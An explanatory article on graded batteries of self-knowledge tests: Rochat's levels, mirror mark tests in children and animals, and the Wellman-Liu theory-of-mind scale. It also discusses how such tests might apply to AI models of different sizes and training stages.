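# Graded developmental tests of self-knowledge, in children and across AI model sizes

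## Self-knowledge in children and the idea of a graded battery

Self-knowledge is accurate information that a child, an animal or a machine has about itself and can use or report. It may concern the body, identity, beliefs, abilities or internal states. Developmental psychologists study it through milestones, which are abilities they credit to a child who passes a specified test under specified controls. At about 18 months, for example, many children who see a mark on their forehead in a mirror touch their own forehead. At four or five, most can say what a mistaken person will think. Passing such a test shows an ability, but does not establish whether the child, or anything else that passes, is conscious.

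The milestones come at different average ages, but it is harder to say whether every child reaches them in the same order. If so, psychologists can arrange the tests into a graded battery, in which a child who passes one test also passes all the earlier ones. They could then work out from a child's total score which tests the child passed, which is the defining property of a Guttman scale.

Researchers now give tests of self-knowledge to AI models too. Whether a graded battery validated on children also works for these models depends on why children pass the tests in a particular order. Some orders hold for any system. For example, anything that recognises itself in both old and new recordings must recognise itself in new ones. Other orders may only reflect the pace at which human memory, hand control and speech mature. A language model, a program that learns to predict text, has fluent language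 and no hands, so there is little reason to expect it to pass those tests in the same order.

### Rochat's levels

In *Five levels of self-awareness as they unfold early in life*, the psychologist Philippe Rochat (2003) set out a scale that later researchers have used to frame their own studies. Rochat introduces it with the example of a child who looks in a mirror, unaware of a yellow sticker on their forehead. The child might respond to the reflection in six ways, ranging from not noticing that it is a reflection to worrying about how the sticker looks to other people.

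| Level | What the child can do | Age | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, confusion | Takes the reflection for more of the room, or for another creature | None; Rochat holds that infants are past this at birth | Birds fly into mirrors; dogs, cats and monkeys threaten their reflections |
| 1, differentiation | Tells its own touch and movement from everything else | Birth | Newborns respond differently to their own hand and to another person's finger |
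| 2, situation | Relates its body to the things around it | End of the second month | Infants explore sounds that they make with a pacifier; from about four months they reach according to distance and balance |
| 3, identification | Treats the mirror image as standing for its own body | About 18 months | Children touch the mark on themselves |
| 4, permanence | Recognises itself in pictures and films from the past | About 3 to 4 years | Children reach for a sticker that they see in a video replay |
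| 5, self-consciousness | Represents how it appears to others | 4 to 5 years, with embarrassment from 2 to 3 | Children understand false beliefs; they hide or freeze before a mirror |

The evidence for level 1 starts with the rooting response, in which newborns tend to turn their head towards a touch on the cheek. When infants touch their own cheek, they feel the contact in both the hand and the cheek, but they feel someone else's touch only on the cheek. Rochat and Hespos (1997), in *Differential rooting response by neonates*, compared the two kinds of touch in five newborns and eleven four-week-olds. The newborns rooted significantly more to the experimenter's finger than to their own hand, while the four-week-olds showed the opposite pattern. Both groups told the touches apart, which is all that level 1 requires. However, the newborn sample was small, and a test that counted more rooting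 to the outside touch as success would fail the older infants. Rochat also relies on newborns' imitation of facial expressions, but concedes in *Self-Unity as Ground Zero of Learning and Development* (2019) that this evidence is still controversial.

The central experiment for level 2 uses a pacifier wired to a sound generator. In *Emerging self‐exploration by 2‐month‐old infants*, Rochat and Striano (1999) gave it to newborns and two-month-olds under two conditions. In one, the pitch rose and fell with the pressure of the infant's mouth. In the other, sucking hard enough still triggered a sound, but its pitch was random. When pitch followed pressure, the two-month-olds hovered more often at the pressure that triggered the sound, and above that threshold they pressed more gently on average. The newborns showed no such difference between conditions. Rochat takes the two-month-olds' behavior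 as the start of a "contemplative stance", in which infants explore what their own actions bring about.

Newborns may instead fail simply because they retain too few sounds to notice the pattern, in which case we would learn little about the self from the step from level 1 to level 2. Spisak, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Computational models of the emergence of self-exploration in 2-month-old infants*, simulated the experiment with two kinds of learning program and varied seven things that might change in two months: outcome prediction, liking for novelty, fatigue, strength, memory, and noise in hearing and in movement. In both programs the key factor was memory, meaning the number of past sounds the program could take into account, though a simulation cannot show what happens inside an infant.

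Level 4 is based on work by the psychologist Daniel Povinelli and colleagues, which Rochat reviews. Children aged three and under tend to reach for a large sticker on their head when they watch themselves on live video, but not when they watch a replay from three minutes earlier. One three-year-old, Jennifer, said the girl on the screen was Jennifer and noticed the sticker, then asked, "but why is she wearing my shirt?"

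Embarrassment would be out of order if Rochat's levels were treated as a strict scale. Rochat takes it as a sign that children have begun to see themselves through other people's eyes, which is level 5. Yet it appears at two or three, before most children pass the delayed video test of level 4. Rochat admits that the link between this early, evaluative sense of self and the later, more reflective one "remains for the most part a mystery".

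Rochat's scheme arranges findings from separate studies of different infants. Rochat did not give the whole set of tests to the same children and check whether anyone passed a later one after failing an earlier one. The closest study to this, *A longitudinal study of the emerging self* (Kristen-Antonow, Sodian and colleagues, 2015), covers two of the levels. It followed 89 children in Munich, who took the mirror test at 24 months and the delayed video test at about four years. Of the 69 with usable mirror results, 68 per cent passed. Among the 49 with results on both tests, the correlation was 0.26, short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. This is weak support for the idea that one growing ability underlies both levels. The study also could not test their order, because every child took the mirror test at two and the video test at four, so it would have missed any child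 able to pass the video test first. Few studies in this area follow children over time. *Who Am I?* (2024), which tracked 74 children over three months through their parents' reports, describes a field dominated by single-occasion mirror studies and found no strong developmental predictor of self-reflection.

### False-belief tasks, and two ways of measuring

Rochat ties level 5 partly to the false-belief task, which tests whether someone can predict what a person with a mistaken belief will do, think or say. The task has two standard forms.

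Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the change-of-location task in 1983. An experimenter tells a child a story in which a boy puts chocolate in one cupboard and leaves, and his mother then moves it to another. The experimenter asks where the boy will look for the chocolate when he comes back. To answer correctly, the child has to name the cupboard where the boy left it, even though the child knows it has been moved.

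In the unexpected-contents task, the experimenter shows the child a familiar sweet box, asks what is inside, and opens it to reveal pencils. The experimenter then asks what a friend who has not looked inside will think it holds. Younger children tend to answer "pencils". This question tests the child's understanding of other minds, but the experimenter can also ask what the child thought before the box was opened, which tests the child's understanding of their own past belief.

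The change-of-location form is less directly linked to self-knowledge. Rochat argues that children who understand that another person's belief is false must also understand that their own is right. That may be true, but the task does not test it, because children never have to say anything about themselves.

Both tasks, in this form, are explicit measures because the experimenter asks for an answer or a deliberate choice. With an implicit measure, researchers infer knowledge from behaviour they did not ask for, most often gaze. In a false-belief study, a camera may record whether a toddler looks at the first cupboard before the boy reaches for it. Implicit measures let researchers study infants who cannot talk, but the results are more open to interpretation. At five or six months, for instance, infants look longer at a video of another baby than at one of themselves. Rochat declines to call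 this self-recognition, because a baby that has merely grown used to a face will also prefer a new one.

Rochat describes the awareness at levels 0 to 2 as implicit and at levels 3 to 5 as explicit, but the test methods change at about the same point. Evidence for the lower levels comes from rooting, sucking and reaching, while evidence for the upper levels comes largely from mark removal, naming and answers to questions. Level 3 appears more than a year after level 2, and some of that gap may be due to the change in method. Rochat's 2019 paper leaves the cause of the passage from implicit to explicit self-awareness "wide open".

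The border between the two kinds of measure isn't sharp either. In the Munich study, children scored 4 if they touched the sticker before any prompt, fewer points the more prompts they needed, and 0 if they never touched it. The average was 1.8, so more than half of these four-year-olds either needed prompting or failed. The age at which children are judged to have reached permanence therefore depends on how much help the tester allows.

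### Why an order of difficulty is not yet a developmental sequence

If more children pass test A than test B, the tests have an order of difficulty. Calling that order a developmental sequence makes the stronger claim that each child acquires A before B, and explaining the sequence makes a stronger claim still. Psychologists argued for years about the difference in connection with Jean Piaget, who held that children's thinking passes through stages in the same order everywhere and took that constant order as evidence that the stages were real.

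Charles Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, objected that many of Piaget's orders were "measurement sequences", in which the later ability consists of the earlier one plus something more. Multiplication is repeated addition, so a child who cannot add cannot pass a valid test of multiplication. If a child passed only the multiplication test, researchers would conclude that one of the tests was faulty. The order is certain before anyone collects data, so we learn more about the tests than about children by finding it. Parts of Rochat's ladder have this form. Level 2 is the differentiation of level 1 plus a sense of where the body is, so it could hardly come first.

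John Flavell had made much the same point in 1972, warning that the path from logical to developmental priority can be "an extremely slippery one", and a commentary printed alongside Brainerd's article repeated his warning. The commentary's example was conservation, the understanding that a lump of clay keeps its amount and weight when its shape changes. Children usually grasp this for amount before weight. Brainerd considered that order logically necessary. The commentator suspected that the order could have been reversed in some environment, and that someone would then have "proved" the reverse order necessary. Another commentator, the anatomist Kathleen Gibson, pointed out that logic does not explain the delay. If B is A plus something, children still need time to acquire the something, and brain maturation may determine how long that takes.

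Children can also develop one ability before another because the first helps cause the second without being part of it. In the Munich study, children who paid more attention at 12 months to an adult copying their actions tended to do better on the delayed video test three years later, with a correlation of 0.36. The definitions of the two abilities don't imply this link. Noticing imitation might help build a lasting sense of self, or both might depend on something else, and the correlation doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

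Permanence may follow identification partly because the test for it uses video, which young children find confusing. The delayed video test requires a child to connect a screen with the present moment, and Kristen-Antonow and colleagues cite research in which young children had trouble doing so even when the video showed a surprising object in the room rather than themselves. Children also do worse on the mirror test when a live video replaces the mirror.

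By the 1980s the debate had settled on a more modest view than Piaget's stages. Fischer and Bullock (1984), in *Cognitive Development In School-Age Children*, concluded that children change gradually and at different rates in different domains, though orderly sequences do appear within a single domain among similar children. They also warned that most studies could detect only how fast children moved along a fixed sequence, and so could not have found a different one. The few studies that looked for different orders found them. Whether children seem to follow the same order also depends on how broadly the researcher describes the steps. One child may understand the role of "father" first and another the role of "mother", but their sequences look the same if the researcher describes both steps as "grasps a single social role". Rochat's levels are similarly broad, which makes a universal order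 easier to find but less informative.

### Model size, checkpoints and post-training

A language model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step until the model predicts text well. "Model size" usually means the number of parameters, which ranges from millions to more than a trillion. "Scale" can also mean the amount of training text or computation, and the three need not increase together. Developers often save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. After this general stage, they train the model further on example conversations, people's ratings of its answers, and tasks with checkable results. This second stage, called post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant and usually teaches the model its name and who made it.

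Psychologists compare ages by testing children of different ages once, in a cross-sectional study, or by testing the same children repeatedly, in a longitudinal study. Comparing models of different sizes resembles a cross-sectional study. It can show that larger models pass more tests, but not the order in which any one model acquired the abilities. The models may also differ in training data or post-training as well as in size. And because a small model has finished training and does not grow into a large one, it is more like a small adult than a young child.

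Testing checkpoints of one model resembles the longitudinal study and in some respects improves on it. Testing doesn't change a saved copy, so there are no practice effects, and no subject drops out or loses interest. The Munich researchers began with 89 children and had usable delayed video results for 55. But one training run is comparable to one child, so it takes several runs from different random starting points to show whether the order in which abilities appear is typical. A checkpoint from the middle of training may also perform worse than a model whose training was planned to end there, because developers usually make smaller adjustments towards the end, which tends to improve the result.

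Post-training has no close parallel in childhood. A model that gives its own name correctly may have learned it much as a child learns a home address, because someone supplied the answer. Comparing the model before and after post-training helps to show this, but a low score before post-training may reflect the test's format rather than a lack of self-knowledge. At that stage, a model given a question may continue the text, perhaps with more questions, instead of answering.

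## The mirror mark test in children and animals

Results on the best-known test of self-knowledge, the mirror mark test, also depend heavily on its format. A tester marks a part of a child's or animal's body that it can see only in a mirror, then watches whether it touches that spot on its own body. A child or animal that does so has used the reflection to learn something about itself. One that doesn't may not recognise itself, or may have noticed the mark and left it alone.

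### Procedure, controls and ages

The psychologist Gordon Gallup reported the first version of the test in *Chimpanzees* (1970). *The Mirror Test* (Gallup, Anderson and Shillito, 2002) describes the procedure. The chimpanzees lived in separate cages, and for ten days each had a full-length mirror outside its cage. At first they made social displays at the reflection, as they would to another chimpanzee. Within a few days they began to use the mirror to groom places they couldn't otherwise see. Gallup then anaesthetised them and painted an odourless red dye on one brow and the top of the opposite ear. After they woke, they rarely touched the marks until the mirror came back. They then used it to guide their fingers to the marks, and some sniffed their fingers afterwards. Macaques of three species had three weeks with a mirror and did none of this.

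Three controls help rule out other explanations. A session without the mirror shows how often the animal touches the marked spot anyway. A sham mark, which the tester applies in the same way but without visible colour, shows whether the animal responds to the feel of the mark. A mark the animal can see directly, for example on the wrist or belly, shows whether it cares about marks at all. Monkeys that ignore marks on their faces respond to those they can see directly, so indifference doesn't explain why they fail the mirror test.

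Beulah Amsterdam, a clinical child psychologist, independently devised a version for infants, with rouge on the nose, and reported in 1972 that 65 per cent of those aged 20 to 24 months recognised themselves. In a 1979 book that became the standard reference, Michael Lewis and Jeanne Brooks-Gunn compared infants' behaviour before and after marking. None of their infants passed at 9 or 12 months, roughly a quarter did at 15 to 18 months, and about three-quarters did at 21 to 24 months. *Mirror-image responses and the development of self-recognition*, a thesis on 77 infants, reported 52 per cent for those aged 19 to 24 months. By these figures, only a minority of children pass at 18 months, the age that textbooks usually give.

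Bard, Todd and colleagues point out in *Self-awareness in human and chimpanzee infants* (2006) that research on children and research on animals have since followed separate models. Testers mark children without anaesthetising them. In Kristen-Antonow and colleagues' Munich study, a parent wiped the child's nose with a cloth that carried hidden traces of lipstick. The experimenter then made sure the child looked into the mirror at least three times, once for two seconds or more. This guards against inattention, but it doesn't show whether a child who leaves the mark alone would bother with any mark.

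Practice at touching their own bodies may help children recognise themselves in a mirror earlier. Jeffrey Lockman and colleagues put small vibrating discs on the foreheads and cheeks of toddlers aged about 14 months, who reached up to find them. According to Medical Xpress (2024), the toddlers who touched their faces more recognised themselves about two months earlier than the others. Children may therefore take longer to pass the test partly because they must learn to reach for a spot they can't see.

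### Recognition in a delayed video

A mirror image moves whenever the child moves, so children might recognise themselves by matching movements. The delayed video test removes that cue by showing the child a recording from about three minutes earlier. To reach for the sticker on their head, children must recognise their own appearance in the recording and realise that the sticker is still there. Povinelli and colleagues reported in 1996 that no two-year-olds, about a quarter of three-year-olds and about three-quarters of four-year-olds reached for it. Most children therefore pass this version roughly two years after they pass the mirror test.

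Children usually pass the mirror test before the delayed test, but this order isn't logically necessary. The delayed test adds a demand on memory, but it also removes a cue, the match between the child's movements and those in the image. Ross, Yilmaz and colleagues note in *Cultural differences in self-recognition* (2016) that children can solve the mirror test through movement or through knowledge of their own features, and that they pass it before they can reliably pick themselves out in photographs. A child who knew their own face well from photographs but had never seen a mirror might pass the tests in the opposite order. Noticing the match in movement isn't enough to pass the mirror test, since infants as young as three months can detect a mismatch between movements they feel and movements they see, more than a year before most of them touch a mark.

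### Why some children leave the mark alone

Most of these ages come from Western children. In a 2011 study by Tanya Broesch, Philippe Rochat and colleagues, only two of 82 Kenyan children aged 18 to 72 months passed a simplified mark test or oriented to the mark. In a second experiment, most Canadian and American children touched the mark, but far fewer children in rural areas of other countries did. These results are hard to compare with the standard figures for infants, because the procedure was different and most of the children were over three. It also seems unlikely that nearly all Kenyan six-year-olds fail to recognise themselves.

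Broesch and colleagues suspected that compliance explained the Kenyan result. A child whose parents value obedience may assume that the adult put the mark there on purpose, and leave it. Rochat, Broesch and Katherine Jayne followed this up in 2012 with 86 children aged 14 to 52 months. In one condition only the child wore a mark, and in the other the parent and the experimenter wore one too, so that a mark looked normal. Similar proportions passed in both conditions, but children were more hesitant to remove the mark when everyone wore one. This makes compliance a more plausible explanation for the Kenyan result, but producing a pass rate near zero would require stronger social pressure.

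Lack of experience with mirrors is another possible reason, but the evidence for it is weak. Ross and colleagues cite a 1986 study in which Bedouin infants who had never used mirrors passed at the same age as Israeli infants who had. They also cite longitudinal studies in which repeated testing gave children extra time with a mirror but didn't lead to earlier recognition.

Some researchers think self-awareness itself develops differently across cultures. Heidi Keller and colleagues found that German, Greek and Costa Rican infants were more likely to pass at 18 to 20 months than infants of the Nso, a farming people in Cameroon. They linked this to parenting, suggesting that face-to-face contact encourages infants to see themselves as separate individuals, while constant body contact encourages them to see themselves as part of a group. In later work by Joscha Kärtner and colleagues, mothers'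 goals for their children predicted mirror recognition better than where the families lived did.

*Mirror Self-Recognition in ni-Vanuatu Toddlers* (Petrović, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence that helps to choose between these explanations. The study tested 56 children aged 17 to 36 months in a rural farming community in Vanuatu, and 29 per cent passed, the youngest at 24 months. The rate rose with age until most children passed by the end of their third year, so a study that stopped at 24 months would have missed nearly all of the successes. Children who passed also tended to show more embarrassment and to groom themselves more in front of the mirror. Compliance alone would not predict this, because a child who recognised themselves but obediently left the mark alone could still look embarrassed. Children who did well on the main test also tended to do well on a control test with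 a mark on the leg, but this correlation is less informative, since a child who leaves marks alone would do badly on both.

### A second test that reverses the order

Ross and colleagues asked whether a different test would favour different children. They tested 86 infants aged 15 to 18 months: 31 in Dundee, Scotland; 22 in Istanbul; and 33 in Ikelenge, a rural part of Zambia. For the mirror test, the mother discreetly put a sticker on the infant's forehead, and the infant passed if they reached to within two centimetres of it unprompted.

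The other test was the body-as-obstacle task, which goes back to Piaget's observation of his daughter trying to pick up a rag while she stood on it. The researchers attached a mat to the axle of a toy shopping trolley, stood the infant on the mat and encouraged them to push the trolley to their mother, two metres away. The infant's weight held the trolley back. Infants passed if they stepped off and then moved the trolley, and failed if they tried five times while standing on the mat. They must understand that their body is a heavy object that can get in the way, but they don't need to care how they look. In an earlier study by Chris Moore and colleagues, 21-month-olds did better than 15-month-olds on this task, but not when a heavy object replaced the child on the mat, so the difficulty seemed to come from thinking about one's own body.

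Jarrett (2016), in *Cross-cultural studies of toddler self-awareness have been using an unfair test*, gives the pass rates:

| Group | Mirror mark test | Body-as-obstacle task |
|---|---|---|
| Dundee, Scotland | 47% | 23% |
| Istanbul, Turkey | 41% | 57% |
| Ikelenge, Zambia | 15% | 50% |

The Scottish infants did best on the mirror test and worst on the trolley task. Ross and colleagues describe the Zambian infants as the best on the trolley task, but the Turkish rate was slightly higher and the two groups didn't differ significantly. The Zambian figure leaves out nine infants who refused to approach the trolley, a toy none of the Zambian infants had seen before. If refusals counted as failures, the Zambian rate would fall from 50 to about 36 per cent and the Scottish rate, with one refusal, would barely change, halving the gap between the two groups.

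The cause of the difference is uncertain. Scottish mothers spoke about 32 phrases to their infants in 90 seconds of play, Turkish mothers about 20 and Zambian mothers about 8. Infants whose mothers talked more were more likely to pass the mirror test and less likely to pass the trolley task. But no single measure of parenting made a significant difference once the analysis accounted for where the families lived. The Zambian families may also have been less at ease, because they were the only ones tested by a foreign researcher, who had help from a local guide.

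Whatever the cause, this result is a problem for a graded battery, because the order of difficulty differed between the sites. The mirror test was easier than the trolley test in Dundee but harder in Ikelenge and Istanbul. The tests may not belong on one scale, because infants who passed one were no more likely to pass the other, either overall or within any of the three groups. Moore and colleagues had found a moderate correlation, but they tested a wider range of ages, so the correlation may only reflect older toddlers doing better at both tests.

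### Whether touching the mark shows recognition

In *Self-recognition in primates*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (1995) doubted that even chimpanzees had passed. She argued that the pattern Gallup reported could arise without any use of the mirror. Chimpanzees often touch their faces, and some touches will land on a mark by chance. Testers always ran the session without the mirror first, a few hours after the anaesthetic. If the animals were still slightly drowsy, they would touch their faces less in that session than in the later one with the mirror. Monkeys touch their faces less often, so they would rarely hit the mark in either session.

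Gallup told Nautilus that the original result was so clear that "it didn't require any statistics". Heyes complained that Gallup had published only group totals, and said the effect looked modest when other researchers gave more detail. Thirty chimpanzees that Povinelli and colleagues tested in 1993 touched their marks an average of 2.5 times without the mirror and 3.9 times with it, but the numbers varied widely between animals. In another study, only one of eleven chimpanzees touched its marks more when the mirror was present.

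Heyes proposed an experiment to settle the matter. Testers would mark one brow and the opposite ear, then count touches to marked and unmarked places, with and without the mirror. If chimpanzees used the mirror, they would touch the marked places more than the unmarked ones only when it was there. Povinelli and colleagues published a similar study in 1997, *Chimpanzees recognize themselves in mirrors*, and reported that their data falsified the central predictions of Heyes's account. As Gallup and colleagues describe the results, the chimpanzees touched the marked brow and ear almost exclusively, and only when they could see themselves. Their interest was also strongest just after the mirror appeared and then faded, whereas animals recovering from an anaesthetic should touch themselves increasingly often.

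This largely rules out the anaesthetic explanation, which never applied to children. Heyes also argued that using a mirror to find a mark on the body doesn't show that an animal has a concept of itself, and this objection applies to children too. Gallup disagrees, arguing that an animal can't work out whose reflection it sees unless it already has some sense of self. Gallup also expects animals that recognise themselves to be able to use their own experience to infer what others know and want. In *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, Heyes (1998) surveyed studies of self-recognition, deception and related behaviour, and found no substantial progress towards showing that apes have concepts such as "want" and "know".

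Chimpanzees' behaviour at different ages is also a problem for Gallup's view. In the 1993 data, chimpanzees explored their bodies in front of the mirror more often as they grew up, then much less often once they were mature. Heyes asked whether it was plausible that they acquire a self-concept and then "promptly lose it upon reaching adulthood". Older animals may just have lost interest, but if the test depends on interest, we can't use it to tell which animals have a self-concept.

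Mark test results also don't match other evidence about conscious perception. *Through the looking glass*, a 2022 study of dolphins, points out that macaques and carrion crows show the same behavioural and neural signs of conscious perception that researchers use in humans. Yet carrion crows fail the mark test, and researchers dispute whether macaques pass it.

### The cleaner wrasse

The dispute intensified when a small reef fish, the cleaner wrasse, appeared to pass the test. It eats parasites off the skin of larger fish, so it is good at noticing spots. It can't touch its throat, but like many fish it scrapes its body against the ground to remove an irritant. Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019), in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, treated scraping as the equivalent of a chimpanzee touching its mark.

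Researchers gave ten wild-caught wrasse a mirror. Seven attacked the reflection on the first day, but the fighting stopped within a week. Around the third to fifth days these fish began to behave oddly in front of the mirror, for example by swimming upside down, which they never did in front of another fish behind glass. The researchers then anaesthetised fish and injected a little coloured gel under the skin to make a brown spot that resembled a parasite. Four fish had the mark on the throat, where they couldn't see it directly. Three of the four scraped their throats, 37 times in all, when they had both a coloured mark and a mirror. None did so before marking, with a colourless sham mark, or with a coloured mark and no mirror. The researchers ignored scraping by the fish with marks on their heads, because some of these fish had scraped their faces before getting a coloured mark.

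The primatologist Frans de Waal (2019) objected in *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* that a wrasse might scrape itself because it sees what looks like another fish with a parasite. He also thought the injection probably hurt or itched. The sham mark shows that the sensation alone didn't cause the scraping, but the fish might need to feel something and see a spot at the same time. Rhesus monkeys, which fail the ordinary test, will use a mirror to groom around a head implant that they can also feel.

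In *Which Primates Recognize Themselves in Mirrors?* (2011), the psychologist James Anderson and Gallup set a strict standard for any new species. The animal must become less social towards its reflection, use the mirror unprompted to inspect hidden parts of its body, and then respond to a mark it could not have known about. They used this standard to reject claims about monkeys. Rhesus monkeys with years of mirror experience, for instance, started displaying at their reflections again when someone just moved the mirror to another side of the cage. In 2020 they argued that the evidence for wrasse also fell short.

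Kohda and colleagues responded with new experiments in 2022. All 14 new fish with a brown throat mark scraped their throats, but only when they had a mirror. Blue and green marks, injected the same way, didn't have this effect. Wrasse that saw another fish with a brown mark didn't scrape themselves, which counts against de Waal's suggestion that they were reacting to a parasite on another fish. Unlike the rhesus monkeys, they also didn't become aggressive again when the researchers moved the mirror. But the brown marks were still injected, so the fish may have needed to feel something as well as see the mark.

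The team's next study, in 2023, bears on that doubt because it used photographs. Wrasse familiar with mirrors attacked photographs of strangers but not of themselves. When the researchers showed fish photographs of themselves with a parasite-like spot added to the throat, six of eight scraped their own throats, although they had no mark to feel. Matching movements can't explain this result, because a photograph doesn't move with the fish. There is now good evidence that cleaner wrasse connect an image of themselves with their own bodies, although it comes mainly from one research group and covers only marks that look like parasites.

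In their 2019 paper, Kohda and colleagues argued that researchers can't count a result as proof of self-awareness in apes and then dismiss the same result in fish. They didn't conclude that the fish are self-aware. They preferred the interpretation that the wrasse treats the reflection as part of its own body, and that passing the test requires no more than this. On that interpretation, the mark test may require less of children too. After the photograph study, the team made the stronger claim that the fish have a mental image of themselves and a form of self-awareness. The study is better evidence for the mental image than for self-awareness, since a fish could remember what it looks like without being able to reflect on itself.

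### What a failure can mean

Failures are harder to interpret than passes, and some species have produced both. *Roosters do not warn the bird in the mirror* (2023) lists Eurasian magpies among the birds reported to pass, but cites a study that casts doubt on this. In the original magpie study, only two of five birds passed. *A comparative study of mirror self-recognition in three corvid species* (Vanhooland, Szabó and colleagues, 2022) found no evidence of self-recognition in ravens, carrion crows or azure-winged magpies.

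Gorillas are the most puzzling case, because chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans have all shown signs of recognising themselves but gorillas mostly haven't. In a 2022 review, Lindsay Murray, Anderson and Gallup checked whether poor experiments could explain this by scoring every published gorilla study against 15 criteria of method, such as whether the gorilla could feel or smell the mark. They expected better methods to bring clearer evidence of recognition. Methods improved over the years, but the evidence didn't get stronger, so poor methods alone don't account for the failures. Rearing may matter, since Gallup and colleagues mention one gorilla with long and early human contact that reportedly passed, and a hypothesis that gorillas develop the ability only with such an upbringing.

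*Wild recognition*, a 2025 study, tested wild baboons in Namibia using mirrors set up where they lived. The researchers made the mark with a laser pointer, so the animals could not feel it and did not need an anaesthetic. As a control, the researchers also shone the laser on the baboons' arms and legs, and the baboons often touched those spots. They almost never touched a spot on the face or ear that they could see only in the mirror. Because the baboons were wild and responded to spots they could see directly, neither captivity nor indifference to the marks explains this failure.

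The rooster experiment, by contrast, found a response to mirrors that the ordinary mark test, which roosters fail, had missed. Roosters give alarm calls when they see the shape of a hawk, mostly when another bird is there to hear. They called far less in front of a mirror than beside another rooster, so they evidently didn't treat the reflection as a normal companion. They may have recognised themselves, or they may only have found the reflection strange because it copied everything they did.

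Passing the test can also mean little if the animal was trained for it. In 1981 Robert Epstein and colleagues trained pigeons until they pecked at marks that they could see only in a mirror. Gallup and colleagues compare this to teaching people the answers to an intelligence test. They point out that the pigeons didn't go on to use the mirror to preen, as a bird that recognised itself presumably would.

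### A sharp divide or a gradual one

Anderson and Gallup argue that humans and great apes are the only primates that recognise themselves, and that monkeys differ from them in kind. They cite monkeys' consistent failures, even with mirrors from an early age, years of exposure, angled mirrors that avoid eye contact, or marks made of chocolate paste. Monkeys can learn to use a mirror to find a hidden object, so they understand something about reflections, but no monkey has used a mirror to look carefully inside its own mouth.

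De Waal accepts that monkeys fail the mark test but objects to grouping them with every other animal that fails it. Robins keep attacking their reflections, cats and dogs soon ignore theirs, and monkeys can use a mirror as a tool. De Waal and colleagues compared how capuchin monkeys reacted to a mirror and to an unfamiliar monkey. Females made about 38 times as much eye contact with the reflection as with the unfamiliar monkey, and males about 11 times as much. Anderson and Gallup reply that any animal would respond differently to a "monkey" that copies its every movement, and that the difference therefore doesn't show even partial self-recognition.

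The two positions are closer than they sound, because an ability that appears abruptly can depend on others that build up gradually. The wrasse is a problem for both. A fish that passes the mark test contradicts Anderson and Gallup's view that only great apes do. De Waal's scale puts apes at the top and provisionally places the wrasse with monkeys, so it doesn't predict that a fish would do better than a monkey.

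De Waal proposes a larger set of tests that relies less on vision, including whether dogs notice a change in the smell of their own urine and whether elephants know when their bodies are in the way. Asian elephants have taken both the mark test and a version of the body-as-obstacle task. One of three passed the mark test. In the obstacle task, elephants had to step off a mat to hand over a stick attached to it. The two studies used different elephants, so they can't show whether an elephant that passes one test will also pass the other.

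## The five-step theory-of-mind scale

In 2004, Henry Wellman and David Liu published five short tasks for children in *Scaling of Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. These tasks provide the most thorough check on whether a child who passes one test will also pass another. Theory of mind is the understanding that people act on what they want, know and believe. The scale mostly tests what children know about other people's minds, so a high score is weak evidence of self-knowledge. But it is the best-tested graded battery in this area, and any battery for self-knowledge would share its problems.

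The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Theory of Mind* entry reports a "clear and consistent order of difficulty" among hundreds of preschoolers in North America and Europe. Parts of the order differ in some other groups of children.

### From seven tasks to five

Wellman and Liu started with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. They looked at studies that compared two kinds of task directly, since results on a desire task from one laboratory and a belief task from another might differ only because different children took them. Children tended to understand desires before beliefs, and ignorance before false belief.

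They then gave seven tasks to 75 children aged from almost three to six and a half. They chose five tasks using the results of the first 37 children and confirmed the choice on the other 38. Without that check, the scale might have fitted well only because the chosen tasks happened to line up in the first group. The two tasks they left out also involved false beliefs and were about as hard as the false-belief task they kept, so neither would have added a step.

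| Task | What the child has to work out | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse desires | The child prefers one snack and a man prefers another. Which will the man choose? | 95% |
| Diverse beliefs | The child guesses where a cat is hiding, and a girl thinks it is somewhere else. Where will the girl look? | 84% |
| Knowledge access | The child sees what is in a drawer, but a girl has never looked inside. Does she know what is there? | 73% |
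| Contents false belief | The child finds a toy pig in a box meant for sticking plasters. What will a boy who hasn't looked think is in it? | 59% |
| Hidden emotion (originally "real-apparent emotion") | A boy is upset but doesn't want others to see it. How does he feel, and how does he try to look? | 32% |

The child says what they themselves like or think only in the diverse-desires and diverse-beliefs tasks. Any answer will do, because it only sets up a contrast with what the other person likes or thinks.

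### Guttman scaling

These pass rates would look the same if many children had passed the hidden-emotion task while failing easier ones. To see whether individual children follow the order of difficulty, we need each child's pattern of passes and failures.

Louis Guttman devised a way to analyse such patterns in the 1940s, for attitude surveys. Five tasks allow 32 patterns of passes and failures, but only six of these fit a perfect Guttman scale: failing everything, passing only the easiest, passing the two easiest, and so on up to passing all five. Here are four invented children:

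| Child | Diverse desires | Diverse beliefs | Knowledge access | False belief | Hidden emotion | Score | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | 2 | yes |
| B | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | 3 | yes |
| C | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | 4 | yes |
| D | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | 3 | no |

B and D both score 3, but we can infer which tasks the child passed only from B's score. D's row would fit the scale if one answer were changed, so the row counts as one error. The coefficient of reproducibility is the share of answers that are not errors, which here is 19 out of 20, or .95. By convention, researchers want a value above .90.

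That convention can mislead, because tasks of very different difficulty produce few errors whether or not they have anything to do with each other. If nearly everyone passes one task and hardly anyone passes another, there will be hardly any children who pass only the harder one. The psychologist Bert Green dealt with this in *A Method of Scalogram Analysis Using Summary Statistics* (1956) by estimating the reproducibility that chance would produce and proposing an index of consistency:

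consistency = (observed reproducibility − chance reproducibility) ÷ (1 − chance reproducibility)

The index is 0 when the tasks fit a scale no better than unrelated tasks with the same pass rates would, and 1 when they fit it perfectly. Researchers usually look for a value above .50.

In Wellman and Liu's study, 80 per cent of the children fitted one of the six patterns exactly. Reproducibility was .96 and consistency .56. From these, Green's formula gives a chance reproducibility of (.96 − .56) ÷ (1 − .56), or about .91, so five unrelated tasks with these pass rates would be expected to exceed the .90 threshold.

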